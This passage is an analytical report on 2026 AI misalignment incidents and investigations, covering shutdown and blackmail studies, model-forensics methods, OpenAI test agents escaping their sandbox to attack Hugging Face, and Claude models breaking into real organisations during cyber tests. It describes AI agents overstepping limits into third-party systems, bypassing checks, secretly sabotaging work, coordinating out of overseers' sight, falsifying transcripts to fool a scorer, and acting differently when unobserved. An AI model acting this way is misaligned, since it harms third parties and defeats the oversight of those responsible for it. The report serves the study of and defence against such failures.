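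Some later studies come closer to what they asked for. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of a model's situation, six strategic and six non-strategic, and estimated how much each changed the rate of unauthorised behaviour. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also ran a proper control, a version of the test in which the maths task and shutdown did not conflict.

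The advice about bias applies to the debunkers too. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote the resampling study, so two of the best-known benign explanations come partly from the same people.

### How Palisade chooses its demonstrations

A critic on the forum LessWrong accused Palisade of changing its experiments until one looked scary and then publishing it. A Palisade staff member replied that this was close to the truth but wrong in an important respect. He wrote that the group looks for results that current models can produce and that illustrate a step in its argument about how AI could escape human control. The results should also be clear and "emotionally impactful" to people outside the field without misleading them. He added that Palisade would also publish an interesting result that weakened its case.

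The critic replied that nearly everything Palisade had published before 2025 was frightening and had little to do with AI agents. The staff member largely agreed, saying the group had started out making "scary demos" and had since become more focused. The shutdown experiment came out of a request in an internal memo for demonstrations of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off. The staff member didn't think the result really demonstrated this, but the group found it surprising and published it.

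Choosing vivid examples is normal in public education, and Palisade was unusually frank about doing so. But if a group tries 50 situations and publishes only the two in which a model misbehaved, both results can be accurate and still leave readers with the wrong overall impression. In its fundraising appeal, Palisade describes most current research as "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave in some way under some conditions, and concedes that they reveal less than it would like about when and why models behave that way.

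*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to the blackmail study, is more open about how the researchers searched for failures. It states that they looked for them deliberately and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were testing. In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while the other 11 models together did so in 1 of 220. The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking, partly because they had developed the scenario with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, that model also wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion of a test doesn't obviously explain the behaviour.

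### Model forensics

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model did something harmful. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains its purpose with the example of an AI company that finds its coding agent has deleted the program that monitors it. The agent may have mistaken the program for something that was slowing the system down, in which case a simple filter that asks for a person's approval before any deletion would probably prevent a repeat. If the agent meant to escape monitoring, it might find a way past the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

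The post uses the stricter definition of misalignment, under which the AI system must have known that its action went against what the user intended. If the system caused harm without realising it, the action was a mistake. An investigation is meant to determine which of the two happened, and it may find that the system was not misaligned.

*Model Incrimination* describes the method and applies it to six situations in which models behave badly. An investigator first reads the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about the cause. This written reasoning may leave out the real cause, so reading it can't confirm a hypothesis. The investigator then predicts what would happen under each hypothesis if some detail were different, changes that detail, and runs the model again many times. An explanation becomes reasonably convincing if several independent tests support it.

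A case in *Why Did My Model Do That?* shows why the changes are necessary. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 sometimes revealed a company's wrongdoing to outsiders. It did so less often when the recipient was a reporter (29%) or a regulator (23%) than when it was somebody with money at stake, which would be surprising if its aim were simply to inform the public. The model cited many motives at once in its own explanations. Removing the ethical content from the situation had the largest effect, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often.

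Resampling can also show which part of a chain of thought mattered, but the replacement text has to be something the model might have written itself. Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or moral concern usually had little effect on blackmail. Model-generated sentences expressing the same ideas at the same point reduced blackmail by up to 100%. An investigator who used only handwritten sentences might wrongly conclude that doubt makes no difference.

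All this requires the company to recreate the incident, so it needs at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were. Recreating it is easy in an experiment but much harder after a real intrusion, where the model may have interacted with other people's live systems.

### A lazy model

*Model Incrimination* includes a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot AI model. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check to a code library and then save its work. The library already contained many errors that the check was designed to catch, so the check blocked the model from saving. The model could either fix all the errors or break its instructions and bypass the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. It often wrote in its chain of thought that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

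The investigators first asked whether it was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task, and then whether it knew that the user would object.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It is avoiding effort | With fewer errors to fix, it takes the shortcut less often | The rate fell steadily |
| It thinks it shouldn't fix the errors | Asked what somebody else should do, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
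| It knows the user would object | Given a choice of how widely others review its work, it picks a narrow review more often after cheating | It never did |

The first two results together make a good case that the model tended to avoid effort. The third is much weaker evidence. The model may have suspected a test, been confused by the choice of review, or known it was breaking the rules and been unwilling to hide it. People often ignore rules openly. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but admitted they could easily be wrong.

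The case also shows a difficulty with the definitions. Kimi's shortcut was deliberate, so "mistake" seems too mild, but it doesn't count as misalignment either without evidence that Kimi knew the user would object. A model may also fail to consider what the user would want, and the difference may hardly matter to the owner of the code.

### What a benign explanation settles

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have less alarming causes. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 hid damaging search results about Anthropic from the user and made up others, which looked like deception on the company's behalf. The model had treated the results as a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore. In another, DeepSeek-R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading that a high score would affect its release. It had often interpreted this as an instruction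 to underperform.

Ten cases are enough to show that nobody should infer a motive from an action alone. But they were chosen to make that point, so they don't show what share of alarming behaviour is benign. Some of the explanations are only partly reassuring. In one case, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had taken overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed its concern about the risks. That rules out a secret agenda, but a model with that drive could still do a great deal of damage.

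A behaviour that depends on one line of a prompt can still occur in real use. Businesses write millions of prompts, and some will tell an agent to protect its goals or give it two conflicting orders. If one company in 10,000 wrote such a line by chance, a product with a million business customers would have 100 customers running agents with it. Hopman's team found that passages from real products rarely cause scheming, which suggests the danger is small at present, but the finding covers only the products they sampled.

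The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for such behaviour outside the laboratory. According to Fortune (2026), it examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 698 cases, about one per 260 transcripts, in which a system acted against the user's intentions or took deceptive or covert action. The count combines ordinary disobedience with deception, so it is weak evidence about motives, but it shows that unwanted behaviour also occurs outside tests set in fictional companies.

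Researchers also disagree about how reassuring the explanation for the shutdown results is. Some who worry about powerful AI argue that it describes the danger they had predicted. A model can resist being switched off because it recognises that it couldn't then finish its task, even if it doesn't value its own existence. On this view, clearer instructions fix one case at a time, and a more capable model will find other harmful shortcuts that nobody thought to forbid. Nanda replies that a model that drops the behaviour when told to is much safer than one with a goal of its own that persists across situations. If developers can reliably make models put obedience to people above every task, most of the danger goes away. Grok 4's response to Palisade's clearer prompts suggests that not every developer could do this, at least in 2025.

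Exaggerating such results also makes later, true cases less credible, and the post gives a similar warning about sensational claims about AI behaviour. Suppose that 19 of the last 20 publicised alarms about AI models turned out to be confusion. A manager who knew this would give the next alarm a 5% chance of being real. If investigators then produced evidence ten times more likely under real misalignment than under a mistake, the manager's estimate should rise to only about 34%. Had half of the earlier alarms been real, the same evidence would have raised it to 91%.

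A company that waits for a full investigation before telling anyone takes a different risk, since the model may repeat the behaviour in the meantime. The company can reduce both risks by reporting at once what the model did, how often, and under what instructions, and by restricting the model's access while investigators work out why the model behaved that way.

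## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI had to explain this kind of behaviour after hundreds of AI agents it was testing broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The story came out in stages over six weeks, and later accounts corrected earlier ones on several points.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test with 898 capture-the-flag tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specific known vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes designed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

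### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's live infrastructure earlier that week. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, such as access keys. Hugging Face had closed the way in, told law enforcement, and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It said clearly that it didn't know which model the attacker had used. Its two suggestions, a jailbroken commercial model or a freely downloadable one without restrictions, were both wrong.

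On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were responsible for the incident, which it called "unprecedented". It identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and said they had targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the solutions to ExploitGym.

Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI updated its post a day later. OpenAI now described the "pre-release" model as an internal research prototype that it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that one of the affected companies was Modal, which rents out computing power. Hugging Face then corrected its timeline to clarify that the agents had entered through an application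 a Modal customer had left open, and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact.

The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, and two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of an outside investigation. In its technical report, OpenAI said the agents had run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had mentioned only datasets and credentials in its first notice, which it wrote while still assessing the damage.

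The August reports also dated the start of the incident to May instead of July, and changed the explanation of the agents' motive. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that ExploitGym's automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

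It took time to establish how many models were involved. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited a Bloomberg figure of three, and also noted that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI's August report names two models in the Hugging Face intrusion and describes a third that took over part of OpenAI's own research network on 19 July.

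### Who found out, and when

In its admission, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, based on a Wall Street Journal report, was less flattering. The two accounts are compatible because the ten days run from the attack on the weekend of 11 July, not from when OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI says that an alert on 19 July revealed unusual activity in its own network, and that it connected this to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the company the same day.

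However, "internally" leaves out how much OpenAI learned from Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison (2026) gives the same sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI did find the agents in its own network, but by then Hugging Face had detected the attack, stopped it and announced it.

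The warnings OpenAI had before the attack matter more than the ten days. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory, the program that supplied the sandboxes with software packages. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

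OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It explains that the people in charge of the July repairs didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their importance. That is plausible in a large company, but it means that nobody with the authority to stop the tests knew the full situation. If OpenAI had kept the tests off until it understood what had happened to Artifactory, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened.

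### Reporting the flaws in Artifactory

Coordinated disclosure assumes that whoever finds a flaw can decide to report it to the software's maker. The agents found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory and shared them only with one another. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, could not be told until people at OpenAI noticed what had happened.

OpenAI's first report to JFrog, on 6 July, covered the flaw that had given agents administrator access in June. After the tests resumed, the agents used a different unknown flaw to reach the internet, which OpenAI reported after discovering the attack. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July mentioned a flaw in third-party software but didn't name the product. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) announced a fix on 27 July, and OpenAI named Artifactory the next day. Withholding the name until a fix was ready was ordinary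 coordinated disclosure, though Forlini treated its absence as a reason to demand more details from OpenAI.

JFrog had already protected its cloud customers, but those who ran Artifactory on their own machines, as OpenAI did, had to install the new version. Willison (2026) found eight CVE entries credited to OpenAI in the release notes.

JFrog praised OpenAI for reporting the flaws "responsibly and immediately". It later added that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". This favourable account of both companies depends on which event counts as the first. Agents had first reached the internet through a weakness in Artifactory on 26 May, almost six weeks before the first report to JFrog. Any other organisation with the same weakness remained exposed during that time, although there is no sign that anyone else exploited it. A developer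 that tests its models' hacking skills could avoid such delays by routinely searching the test transcripts for new flaws in other companies' software.

### Capability, containment or misalignment

Commentators disagreed about what the attack demonstrated. OpenAI's July announcement emphasised "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Nobody has published the comparison needed to show that these were unprecedented, either with earlier models or with skilled people who had similar time and access.

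The evidence about the agents' skill is mixed. Security researchers who studied Hugging Face's timeline told TechCrunch that the techniques were old and any capable human team would use them, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. JFrog wrote that the chain of events took three million hours of processor time, which would cost $6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. But the agents found previously unknown flaws in two companies' software, and went from a single Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. METR judged that by working together they got further than even a long-running agent of similar ability probably would have alone. "Unprecedented" therefore seems a better description of hundreds of agents organising an attack without human direction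 than of their methods.

Jake Williams, a cybersecurity veteran, told TechCrunch that a model able to do these things "was not fully contained in a sandbox", Tom's Hardware reported. WeLiveSecurity, a security vendor's blog, blamed people for failing to control the agents. Showing that poor containment was to blame would require evidence about what the sandbox allowed, which alarms went off, and whether better precautions would have stopped the attack.

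OpenAI has published much of that evidence, and most of it supports Williams. The sandboxes relied on a program that could itself reach the internet, and agents had taken control of it less than two weeks earlier. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors available in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since tuned them using what it learned from the attack. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

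But a weak sandbox explains only how the agents got out. Once out, they could still have left Hugging Face's systems alone.

By the strict definition in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the agents were misaligned only if they knew they were acting against their developer's intentions. The evidence available at the end of July suggested a more innocent explanation. Forlini wrote that the models might not have considered the work cheating. A Hugging Face employee told her that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

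The transcripts released in August make that explanation much less likely. The instructions allowed each agent to use only the intended vulnerability and stated that any other approach would fail. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its chain of thought but continued with it. Others refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". METR concluded that the agents that took part also recognised that it was wrong and outside their task.

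One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as permission. An OpenAI researcher pointed out to METR that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some settings, so they may have seen such messages as legitimate instructions. The tasks also encouraged cheating. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

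As in the shutdown tests, the agents were mostly trying to finish their assigned tasks, and nothing they did required a secret agenda or a wish to escape. Unlike the models in those tests, many of them wrote that their method was off limits. That meets the strict definition fairly well. OpenAI called the models "hyperfocused" in July and described their actions as "misaligned" in August. No outsider could rerun the main model, so there is still no experiment like the resampling of the blackmail tests to show which of these written thoughts affected what the agents did.

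The three readings are more compatible than the debate suggests. Poor containment gave the agents their opportunity, their disregard for the rules led them to take it, and their skill determined how far they got.

### Six days at OpenAI

Software companies usually disclose a breach themselves, perhaps after hiring a security firm. OpenAI did this too, with the help of CrowdStrike, but it also let outsiders read its agents' transcripts and publish their own conclusions. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

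On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later.

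The investigators originally had two days, and worked first with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and the collection grew to about 1,300 transcripts. They checked it by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR wrote that the extra visits led to substantial revisions to the report.

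Their main finding was that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found an improvised message board and used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Most were looking for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every case they saw was a small and obvious trial. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, wrote that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst examples, an agent gave a malicious code change a misleading description. The investigators couldn't rule out subtler falsifications.

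The transcripts contained far too much text for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, and even at one million each, 1,300 of them would take one person more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

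METR reports that the analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for a chart and inventing differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One summary of the malicious code change, for example, didn't make clear that the act was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. The count of messages is probably reliable, since the investigators could check it in several ways, but descriptions of motives depend much more on the model's judgement. A second reading by another developer's model would have helped to check those descriptions.

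### How independent was it?

Critics objected to the word "independent" in the report's title. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed on the questions and kept the right to remove any non-public information. It could also decide whether to invite the same people after the next incident. Some critics wanted a neutral body with powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

METR replied to some of these concerns in the report. It took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted in the text, which include some details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from chains of thought to 30, while the private version of the report contained over 100. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and hadn't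 agreed to confirm its claims.

They also acknowledged that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. Their candour is to their credit, but it supports the critics' main point, because investigators who depend on an invitation may soften their wording even if nobody asks them to. Evaluators with standing access would at least not have to negotiate for it after each incident.

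The METR report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly attacking another company and reveals that they tampered with records, so OpenAI clearly didn't use its powers to suppress everything embarrassing. However, the agreed scope excluded the subjects on which OpenAI was most open to criticism: how well its safeguards worked, how it handled the incident, and how agents took over part of its own network after 13 July. OpenAI described all three in its own report, so it wasn't keeping them secret, but the only outside check it mentions is work on "key findings" by CrowdStrike, which was working for OpenAI. The METR report provides strong evidence about what the agents did that week but little about how well OpenAI managed them.

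### The questions METR wanted answered

In July, shortly before it began work at OpenAI, METR published its view of what a proper investigation should involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarised the questions such an investigation should answer. The table compares most of these questions with what the investigation delivered. It also includes a question about a wider pattern, which METR later listed among the investigation's omissions.

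| METR's question | Answered by the investigation? |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved? | Yes, the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Under what conditions did it happen? | Mostly, though OpenAI redacted some background on the main model |
| Which safeguards were active? | Partly. Filters against hacking were off, but METR didn't assess whether they would have worked |
| How did the agents' reasoning change? | Yes, for 7 to 13 July |
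| Did they try to deceive people? | Largely. They did so rarely, and mostly aimed at the scorer |
| Did different agents work together? | Yes, on a large scale |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | No, out of scope |
| Was it part of a wider pattern? | No, out of scope |
| Did particular training runs cause it? | No, out of scope |
| Would the planned remedies deal with the cause? | No, out of scope |

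METR had asked for much more access than it got. It wanted outsiders to be able to run every model involved, search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, retrain models without parts of that data to see what changed. In this case, the outsiders could read transcripts and interview staff, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as the run went on, as did forbidden communication between agents. It thinks that training rewarded the probing, and that the communication grew out of exercises in which agents were allowed to cooperate. Both explanations are plausible, but only OpenAI has seen the data, and a rising rate doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

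It is harder to tell whether the agents would have done something worse without access to the main model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible emergency measure, but it prevents the reruns that would best show whether the model follows its peers or will do almost anything for a score. OpenAI could still allow these tests on a machine with no outside connection.

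In May, before the attack, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, some by breaking out of a sandbox or covering their tracks. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched its own transcripts for intrusions into real systems.

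## The Claude incidents: misconfiguration or misalignment

Anthropic began its search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, and within a day had found three cases in which a Claude model under test had broken into a real organisation's systems. It reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and put most of the blame on a badly configured test. On 9 September it added a fourth case and concluded that the models had also been misaligned. Hardly any facts about the first three cases had changed, but by then Anthropic had run experiments on why the models acted as they did.

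### Three intrusions and a first verdict

All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises against made-up organisations. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the test machines, from a company called Irregular, had a live connection because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The prompt didn't limit where Claude could look. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had turned off its usual filters against hacking for the tests.

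In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In four runs it attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, because it expected the fictional company's computers to install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security firm, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to enter the firm's database. In the third exercise, an internal research model's target machine switched itself off. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

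Anthropic judged these events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The prompt had told the models they were offline, so Anthropic thought they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. Test designers do fill fictional networks with realistic details. Anthropic also found it encouraging that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack once it recognised that the company was real.

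Some facts in the July report already did not fit this account well. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the machines was 2026, which was correct.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the verdict

Anthropic changed its position in two steps. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour, but left open how much the models had understood. The next day, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", from "very low".

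By 9 September Anthropic was confident it had found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic's July verdict relied on the models' chains of thought, in which Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic concluded that Claude believed this. News reports repeated the claim, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) said that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation". In September Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" from the chains of thought alone, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The affected organisations did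 need a prompt warning about what the models had done, but Anthropic could have given it and left the cause open.

The second verdict is more believable than the first because a developer gains little from announcing that its own model is reckless, whereas it benefits from blaming a faulty test, especially one that another company built. But Anthropic also reported that its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved much better. That claim helps sales and needs outside confirmation.

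The fourth and oldest incident happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. A second misconfiguration, this time in Anthropic's harness, kept the command for giving up from working. The model tried to give up seven more times and kept searching between attempts. It eventually broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic's first search missed this case, and staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

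This incident best fits the original diagnosis, because a working exit would probably have ended the run immediately. But only 1% of the model's reasoning passages mentioned that it might be attacking an unrelated party, and the model never questioned whether it had permission.

### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, which spent most of a run of nearly 1,900 actions trying to publish its package on PyPI. It even looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number it needed to open an account, which few human players would have thought was part of the game.

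Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, but rarely did so while it had a task to finish. Anthropic showed each output that the model had received from the computers it was using, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real in only three of its actions, or about 1%. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in 27%.

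The gap probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer whether the output was real, whereas the original could ignore the question. The original had also read a prompt stating that it was offline, which was a good reason to doubt what it saw. If it began 95% sure that the prompt was right, and then saw five independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, it should have put the chance that it was on the real internet at about 63%. A good simulation would fake many signs at once, so they would not be fully independent. Showing the copies the original prompt along with each output would have been fairer. But even a player who was only half convinced that the internet was real should have checked, and Mythos 5 never tested this systematically.

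Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to publish the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged this up to 88% of the time. The figure fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was close to zero when the package went online. The figure jumped to about 40% late in the run, after the software condensed the model's earlier work into a summary, although an earlier summary had coincided with a fall. Neither summary should have added any evidence, so the model's answers seem to have depended heavily on how its history was presented to it.

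Mythos 5's answers also depended on who might read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally, and 27% when promised that its operators wouldn't see the reply. When the model admitted a small chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model then withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%.

Such answers are hard to interpret because small changes in a question's wording can alter them. They also come from versions of the run in which somebody interrupted the model with a question, so they don't show what it was considering when nobody asked. Anthropic therefore also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that turns it into short written descriptions. Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these the tool produced a description indicating that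 the surroundings were real. But the tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own.

### What it took to stop Mythos 5

To find out what would change the model's behaviour, Anthropic resampled the run from just before important decisions, with the additions below.

| Added to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Signs of a real system, such as certificate details | Wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but still went outside the test area in about 45%, as before |
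| A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it |
| A reminder of which systems were in scope, as the latest message | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| No reminder | Never stopped |

Signs that the system was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did, so its belief in a simulation can't have been the only thing that allowed the attack. But the plain statement stopped the upload, so the model wasn't simply indifferent to harming real people. It behaved as if it could continue as long as any doubt remained.

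The scope reminder lost more than half of its effect within three turns. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. This weakens a suggestion it made in July that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed what was in scope, because a rule at the top of a prompt may have little effect after a thousand actions. However, Anthropic added its reminders when the model was already close to a harmful action, and a rule given at the start might have kept it from choosing that plan.

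Another Claude model made up the computers' replies in the longer reruns, and those replies may not have been convincing. Each rerun also started from a transcript that already contained the model's misconduct, which makes further misconduct more likely. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would begin such an attack. AI graders classified the results, and staff couldn't check them all. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. That seems right, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should skew both sides of a comparison about equally.

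### A model that knew, and one that stopped

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When Anthropic interrupted its attack with questions, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it had permission 75% of the time. It usually guessed that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company, because the test network could reach the company's site. In reruns, it raised the question of permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not.

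The model's behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission. It acted against the real site in about 69% of unedited reruns. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read information without changing anything. A direct ban in the user's message cut the rate to zero. Anthropic could have prevented this intrusion with one sentence forbidding it. But being able to reach a website is no evidence of permission to attack it, and the model deleted a user's account during the original run.

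The research model had looked best in July because it stopped without prompting. It had also done more than the others to find out where it was, running tests and writing about 50,000 tokens of reasoning, but it wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence it gathered during this period pointed to the real internet, while the model itself had interpreted only 31% that way. This bias was milder than Mythos 5's, though the two models' results aren't fully comparable because Mythos 5 hardly discussed the question.

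The research model's decision to stop was partly luck. When Anthropic reran it from the point where the real company's name had led it to stop, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of backing off, it would still be attacking after a hundred actions 57% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

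In another set of reruns, the instructions allowed the same model to end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. It quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A model that can't finish or leave an exercise has a strong reason to look elsewhere for a target, so the lack of a permitted way to quit probably mattered as much as the open connection.

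### Reproducing the behaviour

Four incidents involving four different models are too few to compare the models, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

The rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the AI that ran the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks. The difference between the models is more informative because they all faced the same kind of exercise. A gap of about 50 percentage points is strong evidence that something in Mythos 5 contributed to the bad behaviour.

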